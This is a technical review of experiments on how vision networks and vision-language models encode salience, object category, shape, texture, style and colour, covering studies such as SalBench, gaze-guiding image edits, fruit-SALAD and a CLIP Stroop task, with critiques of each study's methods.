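These comparisons concern the final output of saliency models. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) examines the layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Each layer examined produces 512 activation maps, one for each feature it detects. A map shows how strongly the layer responds to that feature at every place in the image.

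The researchers used the 700 photographs that Xu and colleagues had collected with eye-movement recordings. They marked the regions where fixations clustered and sorted them into 12 categories, including person head, text, vehicle and food. For each region, they scored how well an activation map covers it:

score = average over the fixations in the region of (*A* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *A* is the activation at a fixation, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. Suppose a map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and its activations at three fixations on a face are 8, 11 and 14. These lie 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the score is 3. For each category and layer, He and colleagues then averaged the scores of the ten best maps.

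They also tested the network on 80 artificial arrays whose singletons differed in properties such as colour, orientation or curvature. They had no eye-movement data for these arrays, so they averaged the same standardised activation over the singleton's whole area. The table lists the layers from earliest to latest.

| Layer | Person head | Animal head | Text | Singleton in an array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
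| conv4-1 | 2.08 | 1.89 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| conv4-2 | 2.85 | 2.63 | 2.04 | 1.94 |
| conv4-3 | 3.46 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 1.96 |
| conv5-1 | 2.95 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 1.47 |
| conv5-2 | 2.57 | 2.89 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| conv5-3 | 1.21 | 2.04 | 1.10 | 0.38 |

The network had never trained on eye movements, yet some of its maps already responded to the heads and text that people look at. Between conv4-1 and conv4-3, the score for heads in the photographs rises by 1.38, while the score for singletons in the arrays falls by 0.16. If one salience signal explained both scores, they should rise and fall together, so it is doubtful that conv4-3 encodes salience. Maps that detect heads are a simpler explanation for the rise. A researcher who had only the photographs would not see the falling score and might conclude that the layer encodes salience.

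Scores are less comparable across columns than they look, because they depend on how much of the picture a region covers. A map that responds equally throughout a region filling a fraction *f* of the picture, and not at all elsewhere, scores √[(1 − *f*)/*f*]. That is 3 for a region filling 10% of the picture and 7 for one filling 2%. A large object may therefore be detected as well as a small head despite its lower score. Comparing layers within one column avoids this problem.

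Choosing the ten best maps from 512 also inflates every score, since some maps do well on a given set of images by chance. Choosing the maps on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would remove the inflation. The averages also do not show whether the maps that respond best to heads respond to singletons at all.

Coarser resolution could explain only part of the fall in the singleton column. The conv5 layers record position on a grid half as fine as that of the conv4 layers, but the score drops from 1.47 to 0.38 within the conv5 layers, which all have the same grid. Information about which item is odd seems to fade, or at least to become less visible in single maps. The singleton score is highest in the earliest layer tested. He and colleagues left out the layers before it because those respond mainly to edges, so the comparison lacks the layers most likely to encode local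 contrast.

Training the network to predict gaze strengthened its response to heads much more than to singletons. He and colleagues added a small output stage on top of conv5-3 and retrained anywhere from one layer to the whole network. In conv5-3, the score for heads rose from 1.21 to as much as 3.38, while the score for text rose only from 1.10 to 1.38 and the score for singletons from 0.38 to 0.98. They conclude that the model learned to respond to faces whether or not they are salient in a given picture.

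To check that the task caused the change, and not the new photographs, the researchers retrained conv5-3 on the same 6,107 photographs for two different tasks. Learning to predict gaze raised the score for heads from 1.21 to 2.51, while learning to name the type of scene lowered it to 0.47, so the task must account for most of the difference. A layer's apparent sensitivity to salience can therefore depend on whether the things that attract people's eyes are useful for its task.

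Complete saliency models also did poorly on the 80 arrays. On the same standardised scale, DeepGaze II scored 1.66 and two other deep models scored 1.25 and 1.19, compared with 2.57 for GBVS and 3.65 for a classical model called BMS. Maps from conv4-1 alone average 2.12, so the deep models lose information that their middle layers contain. But He and colleagues chose those maps using the known positions of the singletons, which a saliency model has to find for itself.

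Researchers could also use arrays to test the claim by Opiełka and colleagues that early layers of CLIP-trained ResNets suppress salience, by running the colour-swap comparison on each network. If those layers do suppress salience, the average should be negative.

### Asking vision-language models what is odd

Researchers can also ask vision-language models directly about a singleton. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) presents SalBench, a benchmark that turns P3 and O3 into questions. The model must name every property in which one object differs from the rest, choosing from colour, orientation and size for arrays, and from those three plus shape, pattern, focus and location for photographs.

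In two easier versions, the question also gives the position of the odd object, either as coordinates in the text or as a red box drawn on the image. The table gives scores for three of the strongest models when the question includes no worked examples.

| Model | Photographs: no position given | Photographs: coordinates | Photographs: red box | Arrays: no position given | Arrays: coordinates | Arrays: red box |
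|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41.6 | 44.6 | 41.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 74.7 |

These figures are F1 scores, although the paper's abstract calls GPT-4o's 47.6 an accuracy. For one property, such as colour, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's "colour" answers that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of colour singletons for which it answers "colour". The F1 score combines them:

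F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for seven properties. GPT-4o scored 95.5 for colour, 52.4 for shape, 51.7 for orientation, 35.6 for location, 34.8 for pattern, 32.9 for size and 30.2 for focus. Colour matters in more than 80% of the photographs but counts for only a seventh of the average, so rare and difficult properties lower the overall score.

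A high score for colour also proves little, because a model that answered "colour" for every photograph would have a precision of about 84% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 91. Several small models scored close to that. Always answering "colour" would also match the full list of properties exactly in the roughly 37% of photographs where only colour differs. GPT-4o matched the full list in 45.2%.

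Dahou and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to see obvious oddities, especially in realistic scenes. The gap between photographs and arrays is weak evidence for this, because an array has one correct answer out of three, while a photograph has seven possible answers and often several correct ones. In one photograph of 25 lemons, the odd lemon differs in colour, size, pattern and focus. A model that answers only "colour" has found the right lemon and named its most obvious difference, but it misses three of the four expected answers.

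To name the odd property, the model has to find the object, compare it with the others, decide which differences matter, and match them to words such as "pattern" and "focus" in the same way the annotators did. A failure at any step lowers the score, and only the first two steps are clearly perceptual. Dahou and colleagues acknowledge that people also find differences in focus hard to identify. Scores from people who answered the same questions would show how much of the shortfall comes from the wording and the labels.

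Telling the model where the object is should help if finding it were the main difficulty. Coordinates left GPT-4o's scores almost unchanged and improved Claude's by about 3 points. The red box lowered GPT-4o's score on arrays by nearly 16 points, with the largest loss on size singletons. The box adds a conspicuous shape, so it may distract the model from a slight difference in size. Asking about the object by its row and column, with no mark on the image, would be a fairer aid.

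In the arrays, GPT-4o recognised small differences in size and colour less often than large ones. It recognised the difference in size in 93% of arrays when the singleton's area was less than 0.3 times or more than 3 times that of the other items, but in 37% when the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.5. For colour, recognition fell from almost 100% to 66% when the shades were very similar. For orientation, recognition stayed above 96% even for rotations of less than 30 degrees.

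That last figure probably overstates the model's sensitivity. Its recall for orientation was about 97%, but its F1 score was 86.3, which implies a precision of about 78%, so more than a fifth of its "orientation" answers were wrong. The model may have defaulted to that answer when it detected no other difference. Adding arrays with no singleton to the test would reveal such guesses.

To find the source of the errors, Dahou and colleagues tested image networks that vision-language models commonly use. They compared each image's representation with sentences of the form "One object is different in colour compared to the others" and took the closest sentence as the answer. On arrays, SigLIP chose correctly in 55.3% of cases and the CLIP networks in 41% to 48%, against 24.6% for random choices. On photographs, all of them scored below the random baseline of 14.6%, and three scored 0.0%. A network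 without relevant information should score near the baseline, so scores of zero suggest a fixed preference for a sentence that is rarely correct. These scores are therefore weak evidence about what the networks encode, which a linear probe on their activations would test better.

Training on singletons again seemed to help little. Dahou and colleagues built four vision-language models and trained them on a mixture that included a million generated images of grids with one odd icon. On P3, the models scored between 16 and 19 when the question did not give the position. A model that gave the same answer for every array would score about 17, because it would get an F1 score of roughly 50 for one property and 0 for the other two. The trained models may have settled on one answer. The researchers blame current designs and training methods, but Qwen2-VL-72B reached 88.8 on the same arrays without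 this training.

These models all date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores are best read as evidence about the benchmark and that generation of models.

### Editing how much an object stands out

Singletons need a group of similar objects, which most scenes lack. Another way to vary salience is to edit an object already in the scene, whereas pasted distractors leave the original object unaltered. Earlier editing methods directly adjusted the colour, brightness contrast or fine detail of a region. In *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks*, Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues (2017) trained a network to determine the edits.

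The network receives a photograph and a target map of where people should look, and produces an altered photograph. To make the target map, the researchers start from the scores that DeepGaze II gives each location before it converts them into probabilities. They add a constant *k* to the scores within the chosen object, which multiplies the odds of a fixation on it by e*ᵏ*. If *k* is 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so a probability of 0.20 becomes about 0.40.

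During training, DeepGaze II predicts fixations for the altered photograph, and the network is adjusted to bring that prediction closer to the target map. Three further terms in the training objective keep the picture looking natural. The first penalises changes in the features that an object-recognition network detects, the second penalises changes in texture, and the third penalises anything that lets a separate network tell altered patches from real ones.

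Gatys and colleagues tested whether the edits worked on people by making two altered versions of each of 24 photographs. Twenty-three people freely viewed all 72 images, including the originals, for three seconds each. For 21 of the photographs, the edits were meant to make people more or less likely to look at particular objects. In a photograph of elephants, one version drew attention to an elephant in the foreground and the other to a large one behind it.

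| Aim of the edit | Change in probability predicted by DeepGaze II | Change measured in viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Make people look at the object more | +0.43 (+142%) | +0.09 (+43%) |
| Make people look at the object less | −0.15 (−74%) | −0.04 (−22%) |

The edits moved people's gaze in the intended direction on average, but far less than the model predicted. Each person saw all three versions of every photograph, so memory could have affected the result. When the researchers counted only the first version each person saw, the increase was 55% and the decrease was 9%, so the evidence is stronger for raising salience than for lowering it.

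Gatys and colleagues attribute the gap between prediction and behaviour to the edits being partly adversarial, meaning that they exploit weaknesses in the model. When they changed the pixels directly instead of training a network to edit them, they could make DeepGaze II predict any pattern of fixations for a picture that looked unchanged to people. Training one network on many photographs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

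This is a serious drawback for testing vision networks with such images. DeepGaze II relies on a recognition network, and edits that fool one such network often affect others. A ResNet layer might therefore respond strongly to an edited elephant that a person would find hardly more conspicuous, and a researcher would overestimate how strongly the layer encodes salience. Edits that change brightness or colour contrast by a fixed amount are less powerful, but they have no such link to the networks being tested.

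The edits can also change an image's meaning. Gatys and colleagues tried two other network designs that produced distortions resembling scribbled text, presumably because DeepGaze II predicts that people will look at text. The final design produced no such marks, but it was still optimized for a high score from a model that responds to objects as well as contrast. Researchers could check the edited images by measuring the object's salience with an untrained contrast model such as AWS and asking people to name the object in each version. They could then keep only the pairs in which the contrast changed but people still gave the object the same name.

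The largest failures involved people. In one photograph, DeepGaze II predicted that viewers would look at a man 44% less, but they looked at him 19% more. In another, it predicted that they would look at a girl 82% less, but they looked at her 150% more. Gatys and colleagues suspect that only a drastic change, such as deleting the face, would stop people from looking at it. Deleting the face would also change the image's meaning, which the edit is supposed to hold constant. But making a face dimmer and closer in colour to its background lowers its visual salience, even if people keep looking at it. Testing a vision network on such a face would help to show whether a layer responds to the contrast or to the face itself.

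## Crossing category with shape, style or colour

A layer that responds to a conspicuous object may be responding to its shape, texture or colour rather than its contrast or category, since objects of one category tend to share these features. Bananas, for example, are long, smooth and yellow. A banana on a white table also produces a long, curved patch in the saliency map, so a layer that encodes only outlines could seem to encode salience or the category "banana".

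A crossed design can separate category from these properties too, if researchers show every category in every shape, style or colour.

### Choosing objects by shape

*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) uses two sets of greyscale pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds. Set A has 32 pictures, half of animals and half of other things, and each half includes both compact and long objects. For example, the guinea pig and squash are compact, and the slug and wooden spoon are long. Set B has 54 pictures, one for each combination of nine shapes and six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools.

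To check that shape did not reveal the category, the researchers trained a simple classifier on coarse features that summarise edges of different orientations and sizes. It identified the shape in 87.5% of cases for Set A and 69% for Set B, but the category in only 37.5% and 10%, below the chance levels of 50% and 17%. However, coarse features miss fine detail, so fur or wood grain could still distinguish the categories.

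People also arranged the pictures by similarity of shape and, separately, by similarity of meaning. The two arrangements were unrelated in Set B (ρ = 0.006) but correlated in Set A (ρ = 0.475), even though both sets are balanced. The correlation in Set A may arise because two long animals resemble each other in shape more than a long animal resembles a spoon. Only four people rated Set A, so its correlation is uncertain. Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations for Set A to separate shape from meaning.

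They then used RSA to compare these ratings with each layer of four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Most networks already encoded shape in their first layer. The correlation with category stayed near or below the threshold of statistical significance through most layers, rose in the last few, and peaked in the final fully connected layer, which scores each ImageNet category. The table shows the correlations in that layer.

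| Network | Set A: shape | Set A: category | Set B: shape | Set B: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The value of 0.22 for ResNet-50 is doubtful, because the paper's text puts all four category correlations for Set A between 0.34 and 0.42.

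Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. The results support this, but they do not show that category replaces shape, because the final layer still matched shape more closely than category in four of the eight comparisons. Texture could also account for part of the category result.

The Set B results for three of the networks come from an earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), so they are not an independent replication. Kubilius and colleagues interpreted these results more cautiously, concluding that the networks contained only limited abstract category information.

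### The same pictures in the brain

Zeman and colleagues also compared the ratings with fMRI recordings from 15 people who viewed Set A and 14 who viewed Set B. From V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, the match with shape fell from 18% to 10% for Set A and from 18% to 4% for Set B. The match with category rose from −6% to 40% for Set A and from 1% to 6% for Set B. The shift towards category is much clearer in Set A, because in Set B the front region did not match category significantly better than shape (*p* = 0.24).

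In every network, the final layer best matched the front region, and an earlier layer best matched V1. The last three layers still matched the front region after the researchers removed the influence of shape. The order of processing is therefore similar in the networks and the brain, but early visual cortex does not necessarily correspond to early layers. In ResNet-50, V1's best match was around layer 45 of 50.

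Recordings from electrodes in the brain show a less clear separation between shape and category. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) showed Set B to three epilepsy patients with electrode arrays in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to object shape. Of 237 sites that responded to images, 39 were selective for shape alone and 8 for category alone. At 114 sites, the effect of category depended on the shape.

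Such an interaction is hard to interpret when there is only one picture per combination. A site that responds only to fruit of one shape may be responding to that particular picture, a bunch of grapes. Using several pictures for each combination would help tell these explanations apart.

Representational similarity analysis showed no significant match between the recorded activity and category, yet linear decoders could identify the category from every array, and even from data that were entirely shape-based. A decoder can do this if it is tested on pictures used in its training, because it only needs to learn which nine pictures show animals. Testing it on shapes left out of its training would rule out this explanation.

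### Ten fruits in ten styles

Generated images make it easier to provide many examples of each combination. Ohm, Karjus and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 images for *fruit-SALAD*, with 100 for each combination of ten fruits and ten styles, such as watercolour and cubism.

The researchers first used Stable Diffusion XL, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, to make one reference picture of an apple in each style. They then used a second method, StyleAligned, to generate all ten fruits in each style. StyleAligned works backwards from the reference picture to the random noise that would produce it, and lets the new pictures share information with the reference as they form. Finally, the researchers inspected the pictures in grids of 100 and replaced those with an unrecognisable fruit or an inconsistent style.

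A further check was to count how many of each picture's 100 nearest neighbours in a model's representation showed the same fruit in the same style. A combination passed if at least one model could recognise it well enough. Watercolour apples and oranges needed several rounds of generation to pass. The check helps ensure that the combinations are distinct, but it also favours pictures that existing models can easily separate.

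Ohm and colleagues compared 17 trained networks and several simpler measures, such as how well an image file compresses. For each one, they calculated the average distance between the two members of all 4,950 pairs of fruit-style combinations. The patterns of distance differed markedly between models, but the researchers show them only in heatmaps and plots and do not reduce them to a single weight for each factor.

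A simple way to calculate one would be

weight of fruit = *D*(fruit) / [*D*(fruit) + *D*(style)],

where *D*(fruit) is the average distance between combinations that differ only in fruit, and *D*(style) is the average between those that differ only in style. If these are 6 and 4, the weight of fruit is 0.6. A model that ignores style would score 1, and one that ignores fruit would score 0.

Ohm and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales a representation so that it varies equally in every direction. If style causes large changes in a network's activations and fruit causes small ones, this rescaling shrinks the difference researchers want to measure. Repeating the analysis with cosine distance would show how much the comparison between models depends on the choice of distance.

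"Fruit" is also not purely semantic in this set. A cubist banana is still long and an orange is still round, so a network that encodes only outlines could give fruit a high weight. Set B avoids this problem by including every category in every shape.

### Weakening shape and texture by comparable amounts

Researchers can also remove information from ordinary photographs. Much of this work responds to a test that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often classify these images by texture, while people more often classify them by shape.

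Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the cue-conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The test's 1,280 images cover only some of the 7,680 possible pairings of source pictures. Traces of the original shape can survive in the texture, and one of the two properties is often much stronger than the other. The usual score is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

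In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one property at a time. They disrupted local shape by cutting each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. A standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy after the shuffling and 80% after the smoothing, so they concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

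But shuffling may simply have done more damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which smoothly warps the image. They applied both at many strengths to 800 photographs in 16 categories, then estimated how much category information each version had lost.

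For this estimate, a program describes each image by patterns of fine and coarse detail. It then finds the combinations of these features that best separate the categories in the unaltered photographs, and places the altered ones in the same space. Separability, *J*, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of images within categories. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is

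SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(unaltered).

If *J* falls from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

Calibration may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with distortion. In their uncalibrated pilot test, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur. Applying the SDI to the shuffled images would show how much calibration changes the conclusion.

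The index may also exaggerate the damage. The program chooses up to 512 features using the same 800 photographs from which the unaltered value is calculated, so some of the original separation may be accidental, and almost any alteration could destroy that part. Fitting the features on half of the photographs and calculating the SDI on the other half would reduce this problem. Other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends.

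Five ViTs generally kept more accuracy than the five convolutional networks. The table gives averages from the pilot test, with the range across networks in brackets.

| Networks | Accuracy kept after blur | After distortion | After removing colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 68.3% (64.1–75.5) | 72.3% (70.0–74.5) | 91.5% (87.6–95.4) |
| ViT | 83.6% (73.1–93.5) | 84.2% (78.4–87.2) | 96.1% (90.3–99.1) |

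Training probably explains some of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network's design. When images were blurred, a ViT trained on ImageNet kept 73.1% of its accuracy, less than the best convolutional network did, while a CLIP-trained ViT kept 85.2%.

The researchers also tested how well the networks could predict brain activity in the eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset. They fitted a linear model from each network's activations to the brain responses to unaltered photographs. Without refitting the model, they then gave the network altered versions of other photographs and tried to predict the brain's response to the originals. Both blur and distortion worsened predictions less for ViTs than for convolutional networks, so the parts of a ViT's representation that help to predict brain activity are more stable. This does not show that the brain is equally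 stable, because the participants never saw the altered photographs.

### Words printed in conflicting colours

The Stroop task crosses a word with the colour of its ink. People name the ink colour more slowly and make more mistakes when the word "red" is printed in blue than when word and ink match. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted the task by printing ten colour words in each of the same ten colours, producing 10 images in which word and ink match and 90 in which they conflict.

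CLIP first chose between sentences naming different words, then between sentences naming different ink colours. On images where the word and ink colour conflicted, it identified the word in 97.8% of cases but the ink colour in only 20.0%. SigLIP-2 scored 100% and 5.6% respectively.

CLIP seems to match the letters in the image to the same letters in the answer, and the word's meaning may have little to do with its choice. When the researchers printed the nonsense word "zarp" in each colour and added it to the possible answers, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. When they printed scrambled colour words that matched none of the answers, it chose the correct ink colour in 77.8% of cases. The experiment therefore seems to separate mainly spelling from colour.

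Teker and colleagues then altered the image embedding that CLIP compares with text. To represent red ink, they averaged the embeddings of all images of words printed in red, keeping only the dimensions that responded consistently. Because the design is crossed, these images share an ink colour but not a word. They then subtracted the average for the original colour from an image's embedding and added the average for a new one. They did the same for words.

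| Property changed in the embedding | Closer to the new description than the old one | Average difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ink colour | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Word | 100% | +0.093 |
| Both | 100% | +0.117 |

According to the paper's main text, these averages are taken from all the images, but according to its appendix, they are taken only from images in which word and ink match. The main text's account fits the different results for word and ink better, because matching images alone could not separate the two.

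The intervention shows that changing the word part of the embedding changes which description CLIP prefers. The failure with ink colour is harder to interpret. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that an average may capture colour poorly if colour is spread across many dimensions. Their measure also does not record which description was closer before the change, so the 36.7% result could reflect no effect. A linear probe would show whether the embedding contains the ink colour in a form this method missed.

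The wording of the question strongly affected the answers of models that generate text. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour in 31.1% of conflicting images when told to ignore the written word, but in 60.0% when given a shorter question that did not mention the word. In nine other wording tests, which also included matching images, its score ranged from 24% to 97%. The model must therefore have access to the ink colour even when it answers with the written word.

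### Selecting, generating and degrading images

These experiments balance their factors in different ways, and each method brings its own problems.

| Method | Balance between factors | How natural the images are | New confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting objects by shape and category | Equal numbers, but perceived shape and meaning may still correlate | Real objects, but grey and without a scene | Texture, and quirks of individual pictures |
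| Generating fruit in different styles | Equal numbers, with many examples of each combination | Detailed but artificial | Habits of the generator, and selection by people and models |
| Printing words in different inks | Every word appears in every ink | Very artificial | Some inks are harder to read on white |
| Degrading photographs | Depends on how researchers measure the damage | Natural at first, less so as the damage increases | Unfamiliar distortions, and loss of other information |

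Selection is the best of these methods for separating category from shape, because the objects are real and people can judge both properties directly. Its main limit is that suitable objects are scarce, since few musical instruments have the same outline as a particular animal. Generation can fill these gaps, but a program may draw unusual combinations less convincingly. Stable Diffusion XL also processes descriptions with text networks trained by CLIP, which might give CLIP's image networks an advantage on its pictures. Degradation works with almost any photograph and shows how much a network depends on a property, but it doesn't show how the network would combine that property with a different category.

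None of these sets was designed to vary salience, but it often changes with the other factors. The saliency map of a single object on a plain background largely follows the object's outline, so salience probably correlates with shape in Zeman and colleagues' pictures. A match between a layer and the saliency maps could then come from shape alone. Researchers could check this by computing the maps for Set B and controlling for the shape ratings.

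Blur weakens texture and lowers local contrast, so a network that loses accuracy on blurred images may depend on either. Images of fruit in different styles also differ in contrast, and yellow letters stand out less on white than black ones do. Teker and colleagues varied the contrast of the letters and found that CLIP's choices shifted from the word towards the ink colour as contrast fell. But fainter letters are also harder to read, so this result does not isolate the effect of salience.

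Researchers could extend Set B to test salience by making a light and a dark version of each object and placing both on light and dark backgrounds, which would give 216 pictures. Each object would then appear at both high and low contrast, and neither its brightness nor the background's would predict the contrast alone. A layer that encodes salience should distinguish high from low contrast across all six categories and all nine shapes.
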